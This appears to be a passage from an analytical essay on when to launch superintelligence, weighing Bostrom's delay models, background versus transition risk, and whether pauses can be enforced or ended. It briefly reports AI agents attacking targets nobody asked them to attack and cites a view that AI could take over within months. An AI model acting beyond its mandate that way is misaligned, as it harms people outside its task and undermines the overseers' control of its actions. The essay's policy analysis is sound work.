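The best date for the average person may suit few actual people. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the basic model, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another sixty should want to wait almost thirteen years. People in poverty or constant pain also have more to gain from a better life and less to lose, so they have reason to prefer an earlier date.

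Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view generally favours an earlier launch, since it gives extra weight to the old, the ill and the poor. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because the difference in age is too small to make up for their shorter lives.

The answer could change if about seventy years is a full life, after which further years add little. The old would then have less to gain from a launch, and the young could lose the full life they would otherwise have had, so both considerations would favour waiting longer. Bostrom doubts that this view would still make sense if medicine could restore people to youthful health. Many old people reject this view even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at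 most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### How better medicine makes waiting cheaper

Bostrom's most important result for the two-step strategy is that medical progress before a launch could justify a long wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, he suggests that it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching. The first five years would be as deadly as they are now and the next 45 only as deadly as 4.5 years are today, so the whole wait would be about as deadly as 9.5 years at present death rates. With his 2.5% yearly death rate, about 21% of people alive now would die during the fifty years, instead of 71% without the slowdown.

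In the basic model, even smaller medical gains greatly lengthen the best wait. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, halving the death rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 6.6 years, and cutting the death rate by 90% lengthens it to almost 24 years.

The effect is weaker when people discount the future and expect a better life after the launch. The next table is for the scenario where developers already have a system ready to deploy. In its last two columns, medicine lowers the yearly chance of death from one in 40 to one in 1,400 before the launch.

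| Risk when the system is ready | Present death rate, 3% discount | Much lower death rate, 3% discount | Much lower death rate, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

With a 3% discount rate, the longer waits appear mainly when the risk is high. Most of the safety progress comes early, so a long wait adds little safety, and people are impatient for a life that Bostrom assumes will be twice as good. With a 1.5% rate the waits are much longer, though partly because of the lower rate itself rather than medicine. Even if nobody died, people might still want to launch eventually for the better life.

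Familiar gains could therefore make deferral less harmful to people alive now. If limited AI could defeat the main causes of death, they could wait much longer for superintelligence and for any radical change that depends on it. In the forum discussion, Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good way to extend the optimal wait. He adds that if people were safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

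If people launch superintelligence first and then postpone radical change, people alive now may lose even less. All 1,400 years in Bostrom's model come from medicine, not from mind uploading or space settlement. A government that allowed medical treatments for ageing but postponed digital minds would preserve nearly all of the gain in lifespan. However, most people may not endorse these treatments, so some definitions would count them as radical change too. If governments also postponed the treatments, people alive now would lose most of the predicted gain.

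Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve fast enough before a launch. New treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be for the worse, because AI systems just short of AGI could help people make bioweapons or destabilise governments. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk in the table's scenario would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

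Amodei is much more hopeful about the pace of medicine, but he has very powerful AI in mind, which might already pose the danger that people were waiting to reduce. The dispute depends on how much medical progress is possible with less dangerous AI. One forum reader objected that Bostrom calculates how a medical breakthrough would change the best date without estimating how likely a breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because a good chance of a breakthrough would be a reason to wait. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

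Some readers also asked about cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, many of those who died during a delay might eventually be revived. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough for revival, but very few people sign up, and he sees formidable social obstacles to changing that.

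Economic research gives some further support for putting medicine first. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) examines when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for faster growth. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes an example in which AI makes people fifty times richer over forty years but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, or about one in three over the whole period. People who value each doubling of their income equally would accept this trade.

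Jones finds that more cautious people, those with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, would accept an extinction risk of about 2% at most, because additional wealth adds little to their lives once they are rich. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe. (These coefficients concern wealth, so they are not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26, which concerns years of life.) So if safer AI could provide the medical advances first, cautious people would have much less reason to risk extinction for the further benefits of superintelligence.

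### Would people agree to the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of what they want. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people how large a risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doubts they would answer 95%, or even 1%, and expects most to find the question outrageous.

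Häggström also complains that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar point on the forum that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A heart patient, for example, makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from knowing the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient risks only their own life and a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused.

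Bostrom points out that people also care about their families, which can lead them to prefer either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out, but that comparison covers only relatives who are already alive. Someone may also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and Bostrom left that concern to a separate analysis of existential risk. He told readers that governments in practice come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, which seems right.

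Häggström suspects that restricting the paper to existing people lets Bostrom argue for haste without having to take responsibility for the argument. Bostrom said on the forum that he would not endorse this view of ethics all things considered, but that it is worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible one. He also says in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Even so, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion, and that sounds like advice.

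Another reader objected to the 97% figure by citing a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first may be even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing a technology to develop.

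The results also change a lot if people care even moderately about future generations. A reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, these people would wait eleven years instead of eight months. The longer wait would cut their life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of killing everyone from about 19% to about 6%.

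## Does waiting lower the risk, and how long is it worth waiting?

People who delay a dangerous step still face other dangers while they wait. Background hazard is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or, for an individual, heart disease. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the step itself, such as launching superintelligence, ends in catastrophe. Background hazard adds up with every year of waiting, while transition risk falls only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer.

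### Five years, not fifty million

If the only loss from delay were galaxies receding out of reach, one percentage point of added safety would be worth waiting about 50 million years for on the impersonal view. But if humanity also faces a background hazard of 0.2% a year, which is ten million times the yearly loss of galaxies, the same percentage point is worth a wait of only about five years (0.01 ÷ 0.002).

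An annual hazard of 0.2% is in line with published guesses. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a median estimate of a 19% chance of human extinction by the same date from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Spread evenly over the years, each comes to about 0.23% a year.

But both figures include AI, and much of the danger from AI is transition risk. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten. Without it, his estimate falls to about 0.1% a year, and reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use 0.1% for the present, following an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. They cite a study that puts the hazard from natural causes, such as asteroids, below one in 870,000 a year. If that were the only danger,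 a percentage point would be worth at least 8,700 years. Nearly all the hazard that limits waiting therefore comes from human activity, and people could in principle reduce it.

Ord puts existential security before reflection because humanity has to survive long enough to finish reflecting. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 0.2% a year, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting another 350 years. A reflection planned to run for ten thousand years would have about one chance in 500 million of reaching its end.

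### When to stop waiting

Bostrom summarises Binder's simple 2021 model of how long to wait when both kinds of danger are present. In the model, d is the yearly background hazard, p is the transition risk, and safety research lowers p at a rate r each year. To succeed after waiting T years, people must survive the wait, with probability e^(−dT), and then the launch, with probability 1 − p.

Waiting slightly longer lowers the transition risk by r × p per year. It also exposes people to the background hazard, but this makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is d × (1 − p) per year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

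p = d / (d + r),

and at that point people should go ahead. If the transition risk starts at p₀, it takes (1/r) × ln(p₀/p) years to fall that far.

The table shows three cases in which the transition risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 10% a year. The last column gives the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

| Background hazard | Go ahead when transition risk is | Best wait | Chance of success |
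|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (existential hazard) | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.5% (individual mortality after medical gains) | 4.8% | 14 years | 89% |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure for ordinary mortality) | 20% | None | 80% |

Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still prefer launch dates thirty years apart if one cares about humanity's survival and the other about their own. Medical progress would narrow the gap, because the person concerned with their own survival would then want to wait 14 years.

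Other people may have reasons of their own to hurry. A ruler who sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by a rival would go ahead with the transition once its risk had fallen to 9%, even if everyone else would be better off waiting until it had fallen to 1%.

Getting the date slightly wrong does little harm. In the first case, waiting either 15 or 60 years gives a 94% chance of success, two points below the best. But after about 220 years the chance falls back to 80%, no better than launching at the start.

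Safety alone would not justify waiting thousands of years, even in a very safe world. When the background hazard is small compared with r, halving it adds only about seven years to the best wait in this example. If the hazard were one in a million a year, the best wait would still be just under a century, because by then the transition risk would have fallen to one in 100,000. The case for reflecting for ten thousand years therefore has to be that people would learn what they ought to want.

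### What the rule leaves out

Binder's rule treats the years of waiting as worthless except as a route to success, and assumes that success ends the background hazard. It also ignores discounting. A longer formula can include all three considerations. Let w be the worth of a year during the wait compared with a year after success, d₁ the yearly hazard after success, and ρ the discount rate. People should then go ahead when

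p = [(d + ρ) − w(d₁ + ρ)] / (d + ρ + r).

This is the original rule if w and ρ are both zero. It is also the original rule if d₁ and ρ are both zero, because the future is then so long that a few years of waiting hardly matter.

The case for deferral depends heavily on the hazard that remains after a successful change. Superintelligence might make the world safer; Bostrom suggests it could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Creating large numbers of digital minds might not make the world safer. If a change leaves the hazard as it was (d₁ = d) and life is no better afterwards (w = 1), the formula with no discounting gives p = 0, so people should not go ahead while there is any transition risk. If life afterwards is twice as good, they should go ahead once the risk falls to about 0.5%, which takes 37 years in the first case instead of 30.

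A ban on digital minds adds danger only if those minds would have made people safer. People might still lose out under the ban, because they could die before reaching a better life. But delaying a defence against pandemics leaves everyone exposed for longer, and the strategy of taking familiar gains first is meant to avoid such delays.

Discounting can shorten or lengthen the best wait, as it does in Bostrom's models. With the 0.1% hazard and a discount rate of 1% a year, the best wait falls from 30 years to seven if life during the wait counts for nothing. If life during the wait is as good as life afterwards, and success ends the hazard, the best wait rises slightly, to 31 years. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe a similar effect in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In their scenario, economic growth driven by AI keeps raising the risk of extinction. A higher discount rate gives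 less weight to that future risk, but also to the benefits of growth.

The background existential risk and the rate of safety progress may also change over time. Bostrom expects the risk to rise as other powerful technologies appear. If it were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the best wait would be 23 years. But safety research might be slow now and still be likely to make a breakthrough in five years, so someone who looked only at this year's progress could launch too early.

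### Could faster progress be safer?

Waiting could increase the danger if it slowed technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster progress partly because humanity would then spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages before it is safe, with yearly hazards of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. If each stage lasts 50 years, the hazards add up to 0.25, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.25), or 78%. If each stage lasts only 25 years, the chance is 88%. The most dangerous stage arrives sooner, so people living through it might think that moving faster had made things worse. If humanity stopped permanently in the middle stage, catastrophe would be certain eventually.

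Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about going back to 1924. The world may have been safer then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This argument depends on humanity reaching a safe stage, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect that it will. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A planner who weighs consumption against safety would therefore accept dangerous technologies at first, but later give up more and more consumption to reduce the danger. The danger would rise and then fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after an older theory about income and pollution.

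In one illustrative simulation, the hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption were worth the same to people, the planner in the model would never cut the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

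The model may also fit superintelligence less well than other dangers, because it covers the danger of having a technology, while much of the danger from superintelligence may come from introducing it. If developers work twice as fast, they spend half as long on the transition. The total risk then stays the same if the yearly risk doubles, but rises by half if the yearly risk triples because they skip safety tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, and that if all risk came from introducing technologies, stopping altogether would be safest.

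They also assume that everything speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls from above zero to zero. AI development could resemble this example if AI systems speed up work on new capabilities much more than work on controlling AI.

Finally, somebody has to spend the extra wealth on safety. Growiec and Prettner find that when growth raises the risk of extinction and nobody acts to reduce it, a planner for whom extra consumption quickly loses value would almost never choose transformative AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same attitude eventually makes growth safe, because it leads the planner to pay for protection. They assume governments will eventually make this choice well, but cite other researchers who think governments are far from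 doing so.

These results are a strong argument against halting technology in general while people reflect. In the abstract of a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. But in their 2024 paper they observe that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. Selective deferral could follow this approach if people can tell which technologies are protective.

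### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad argues that a more dangerous present often does not make it more valuable to reduce the danger. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction and is equally valuable if humanity survives it. Humanity can then expect only four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Suppose people can halve the risk for this century but not for later ones. Cutting it from 20% to 10% adds a 10% chance of a future that lasts five centuries on average, including this one, so the expected gain is half a century. Cutting it from 2% to 1% adds only a 1% chance, but of a future that lasts fifty centuries on average, so the expected gain is the same. A higher risk makes the reduction larger but the future shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

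This also explains why a percentage point of safety was worth only about five years of delay at a hazard of 0.2% a year. At that rate, humanity can expect to last about 500 years, and 1% of that is five years. The 50-million-year figure assumed that almost nothing would go wrong.

Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan have argued that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. If so, reducing risk becomes much more valuable. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his table and formula give 16.) If the later risk is 1% instead, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.1% but the time of perils lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably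 not survive to the end of it.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. If technology has made the present dangerous, better technology might make the future more dangerous. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. For example, if countries united to act for everyone, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as it would acting only for its own people. The increase would be smaller for India and China because they are much larger. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

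Thorstad also criticises an earlier version of the economic argument, in which Aschenbrenner linked danger to consumption. His first objection is that dangers such as bioterrorism come mainly from technological progress. His second is that safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since linked danger directly to the level of technology, and they believe that their new model withstands his criticism. This change answers the first objection better than the second, because the model still assumes that people can buy safety by giving up consumption.

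Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the danger by bringing the existential risks under control. This possibility is probably the most important one for the two-step strategy. If superintelligence would end the time of perils, making its launch safer is extremely valuable, but so is not waiting too long. If it would leave the other dangers much as they are, the launch and the safety work before it would matter far less to humanity's long-term survival.

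### How fast does waiting make AI safer?

Under the stopping rule, waiting makes sense only if safety research lowers the transition risk fast enough. If that risk starts at 20%, the rate r at which research lowers it has to be more than four times the background hazard. If the background hazard is an existential risk of 0.1% a year, r has to exceed 0.4% a year to justify some delay, which nearly any useful research would achieve. If it is ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year, r has to exceed 10% a year.

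Nobody has measured this rate, and informed people disagree about what it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an additional year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He gave no figure, but if two more years would halve the risk, r is about 35% a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the research group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If the risk took thirty years to fall from 20% to 1%, r would be about 10% a year.

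A two-year delay is too short even at the more optimistic rate. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is about twelve years at a rate of 35% and thirty years at 10%. When progress is fast, each additional year of research prevents a lot of danger, at least until most of the danger has gone. The best wait would be shorter if the easy improvements came first and progress then slowed.

How fast waiting lowers the risk also depends on when people wait. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the AI systems of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them. He calls today's systems "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This supports Bostrom's advice to pause late, but a late pause leaves less room for error if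 capabilities advance faster than expected.

Delaying the launch may not lower the risk if developers keep making the system more powerful in the meantime. Suppose safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year while new capabilities raise it by 15%. A risk of 20% then becomes about 21% after a year. In that case, slowing the work on capabilities would be better than just delaying the launch.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. That autumn, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack.

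In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that without a slowdown, superintelligence could arrive around early 2028. His main evidence is an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. This is evidence that safety research is not clearly keeping up, though it doesn't give a value for r.

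### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and described it as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

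Anthropic has temporarily stopped pretraining, but the rest of its research and development continues. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days and the 14-day wait by about 37. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

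Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, with superintelligence postponed until 2040, about twelve years after Jurkovic's date. The table shows how much each delay would lower a 20% transition risk at the two rates of safety progress.

| Measure | Modelled or intended delay | Fall in risk at 10% a year | Fall in risk at 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
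| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 2 years | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2028 | 12 years | 14 points | 19.7 points |

The table may undervalue the shortest delays because it counts only the extra time before dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic could also use its six weeks to make the next model safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could speed up safety progress for much longer than six weeks.

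On the impersonal view, the twelve-year delay looks worthwhile at either rate. A background hazard of 0.1% a year would add up to about 1.2% over that time, while the delay would cut the transition risk by at least 14 percentage points. But at present death rates, about 740 million people would die during those twelve years, so people alive now would have much more reason to accept the delay if it left room for rapid medical progress.

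## Could a postponement be kept up, and could it be ended?

A twelve-year delay makes people safer only if everyone keeps to it, and it does permanent harm if nobody can end it. Stronger enforcement makes a delay harder to break, but usually also harder to end. Critics of the long reflection think that someone would break it, that nobody would be able to end it, or both.

### From small choices to a world government

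Hanson begins his case against the long reflection with how societies ordinarily change. He thinks it is quite common for many small choices that push in the same direction to add up, within a few decades, to a change that only an enormous effort could reverse. For example, most American cities came to depend on the car as families, shops and road builders adapted to one another, without any government deciding on it. Reversing this today would mean rebuilding much of the country.

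If Hanson is right, a society that wanted to avoid all irreversible change for centuries would have to watch what people everywhere build, buy and teach their children, and intervene whenever a trend went too far, because forbidding a few dramatic steps would not be enough. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic takes coordination against a few exceptional dangers. Hanson argues that preventing all lasting change would take coordination so much stronger and more intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government".

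In his view, people who lived this way for centuries would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If society could move on only after a strong consensus, any small group that liked things as they were could refuse to agree, and the wait might never end.

Suppose a hundred countries must all consent, and each has a 97% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them consent is only about 5%. If only three-quarters had to consent, enough of them almost certainly would. But Hanson expects attitudes to drift together towards staying put, in which case even three-quarters might not consent.

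Some defenders of the long reflection reply that people tolerate a static world quite well. Human tools barely changed for tens of thousands of years, and plenty of politics today is resistance to change. This tolerance makes a long wait more believable, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would not want to end it. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks why people who had managed ten thousand years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

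Hanson's argument is strongest against a wait that rules out everything irreversible. He allows that people might slow change in a few narrow areas for limited times, to think longer about especially important decisions. That is close to what the two-step strategy requires, so its defenders can accept most of his critique if they postpone only a few changes and limit how long they wait.

### Who would gain by breaking the wait?

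Stocker doubts that a long reflection could begin. Ord wants humanity to become safe before it makes any momentous decisions, but becoming safe may require several of them. Stocker argues that removing the danger of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the reflection was supposed to consider whether to create either. MacAskill has suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, but they were meant to examine that choice first too. A reflection lasting ten thousand years would also span about 500 generations. Stocker thinks people might stay committed for that long only if they lived to see the result, but greatly extending human life is another choice the reflection was meant to examine.

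Ord answers that safety may need much less than a world government. He guesses that humanity could become secure with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone else. He also warns that a world government with a single point of control could increase existential risk, through totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. Even his minimum would be a big change, since no nuclear power lets outsiders prevent it from using its weapons. But it would leave most of the future open, so Stocker's objection shows only that some large decisions have to come early.

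Stocker's other practical objection is that whoever breaks the wait first may gain the most. He compares this to the Allies' decision to develop nuclear weapons, despite the risk to humanity, so that the Axis powers would not have them first. If everyone knows that breaking the wait brings an advantage, nobody expects the wait to last, which makes breaking it even more attractive. He concludes that the chance of completing the reflection would then be zero.

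That conclusion is too strong. Suppose ten equal powers agree to postpone settling other stars. If all keep the agreement, each gets a tenth of a future worth 100 units, or 10 units. If one launches early and isn't stopped, the future is worth only 60 units, but that power gets half of it, or 30. If it is stopped, it gets nothing. A power therefore does better on average by launching early if its chance of being stopped is below two-thirds.

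Now suppose each power also thinks there is an even chance that another will launch first and leave it with a ninth of the remaining 30 units. Keeping the agreement is then worth about 6.7 units instead of 10, and the chance of being stopped has to exceed 78%. Suspicion makes the agreement harder to keep, as Stocker says, but enforcement that worked 80% of the time would be enough in both cases. His worry that only authoritarian institutions could provide such enforcement is harder to answer.

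The temptation also depends on what people have postponed. A ban on treatments that let people live past 120 would be very hard to maintain, because almost everyone would have a reason to break it as they aged, and research on Alzheimer's disease would probably bring such treatments closer anyway. Mind uploading might be equally tempting to people who thought it would save their lives. Sending a probe to a distant galaxy is expensive and does nothing for the person who pays for it, so distant galaxies should be among the easier things to leave alone.

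Nearby stars are more tempting if the first to arrive can keep them. Christiano thinks this is probably the main reason speed would matter at the start, and he expects people to abandon the rule of first come, first served before they settle space. People could agree in advance that nobody will recognise early claims. That would remove much of the incentive to cheat, provided that people on Earth could later enforce the agreement against settlers who had decades to prepare.

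### Postponing less, or for less time

One reply to Hanson and Stocker is to postpone only a few specific steps, such as launches beyond the solar system and the creation of digital minds in large numbers. Music, medicine, family life and most technology could keep changing. Inspectors would have to watch launch sites and large data centres instead of supervising everybody. Launch sites would be easier to inspect, since a data centre full of digital minds might look much like one used to design drugs.

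A short list could miss radical changes that arrive gradually. People might start by confiding in AI companions, later leave them money, and eventually want them to vote. No single step would be on the list, yet after thirty years the question of digital minds might be largely settled. Hanson's point about small choices applies here too. The best response may be to review the list every few years and accept that it will still miss some changes.

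Another suggestion, from Christiano, is to separate deliberation from competition. He considers a full pause in competition hard to achieve, because it would have to stop wars and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Instead, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob would take their time deciding what they want. Once they knew, they would tell their AI systems how to use the influence they had built up.

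The plan needs AI systems that reliably do what their owners intend, and Christiano sees problems even with such systems. If Alice and Bob talk while they deliberate, each has a reason to manipulate the other, and to quickly enhance their own mind so they can do it better. Power may also shift while they talk. At the start neither knows who will come out ahead, so both would gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. If they take ten years to agree on the wording, one may by then be far stronger and no longer willing to promise this.

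Separating deliberation from competition would not by itself postpone radical change. The competing AI systems might be conscious and number in the billions, or they might race one another to the nearest stars. Christiano's plan mainly protects people's chance to decide what the resulting power is eventually used for. It would work better alongside a short list of steps to postpone than in place of one.

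In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests beginning with a very short wait. The country leading in AI could pause frontier development for one month, which it might be able to do alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders may decide that they need another month, and then a few more. Similarly, a global convention might have one month to write a constitution covering matters such as AI rights and the ownership of space, and could adopt a temporary one for a year while its members kept negotiating. The process could take months or thousands of years, depending on how much time people found they needed, and they would make each decision with better information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

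The more often a pause has to be renewed, the more likely it is to end too soon. Suppose each vote to extend a pause has a 95% chance of passing. With monthly votes, a pause needs 35 extensions to last three years and has only a 17% chance of getting them all. With yearly votes, it needs two extensions and has a 90% chance. MacAskill's extensions get progressively longer, which reduces this problem.

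Repeated extensions also resemble a danger MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty, until nobody can remove them. A convention that keeps voting to prolong its own temporary constitution could end up in much the same position, even if its members meant well. It would help if someone other than the members had to approve each extension.

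### Letting AI enforce the agreement

AI could make an agreement much easier to enforce. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift, partly because officials die and their successors read the rules differently. Engineers could limit this drift in an AI system by keeping exact copies and comparing them for errors.

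Rival powers might use this to make promises that they could not otherwise trust each other to keep. They could build an AI inspector together, check its design, and give it access to every launch site. In the ten-power example, an inspector that caught four out of five cheats would be enough.

The same tools could keep a tyranny in power. An AI police force that reliably enforced a ban on interstellar launches could also enforce a dictator's decrees. Its builders could give it one narrow job and an end date, such as stopping launches until 2100 and then shutting down. But if its instructions can be changed, a group that seized control could give it a different job. If nobody can change them, nobody can correct a mistake, and a badly worded treaty might stay in force after everyone who knew what it was supposed to mean had died.

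Democracies could also lock in views that people have not thought through. Christiano worries about people using AI to do this, and considers totalitarian rule a small part of the danger. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. A postponement enforced by AI would be a binding commitment, so anyone who shares his concern should want it to cover very little and to expire.

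### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. In several of them, people evade the pause. Development may continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. Governments may exempt national security, which would shift AI towards the military and weaken democratic oversight. The parties to a treaty may cheat, or go to war after accusing each other of cheating.

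A campaign can also backfire before any pause begins. Governments may adopt poorly designed rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. If leaders ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. AI companies may unite to play down the risks, and some campaigners may turn to violence. Talking about AI's importance could intensify the race between countries.

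Even a pause that everyone obeys can do damage. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. It may cause a recession and leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. The system for enforcing the pause may push society towards totalitarianism. And if chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends, giving people no time to get used to weaker systems first.

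Most of these problems would be milder for a ban on settling the stars, which would be unlikely to cause a recession. But the last problem could also arise there. If a treaty forbade launches until 2100 and had no provision for what came next, every major power could have its probes fuelled and ready to launch by the end of 2099.

The last failure on Bostrom's list matters most for deferral. A brief moratorium may harden into what he calls a "permaban", or governments may keep extending it without ever admitting that it is permanent. He suggests two ways this could happen. Leaders may procrastinate each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to wait another minute before getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades left to wait, because a new group of healthy, middle-aged people will have replaced them by the time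 those decades have passed.

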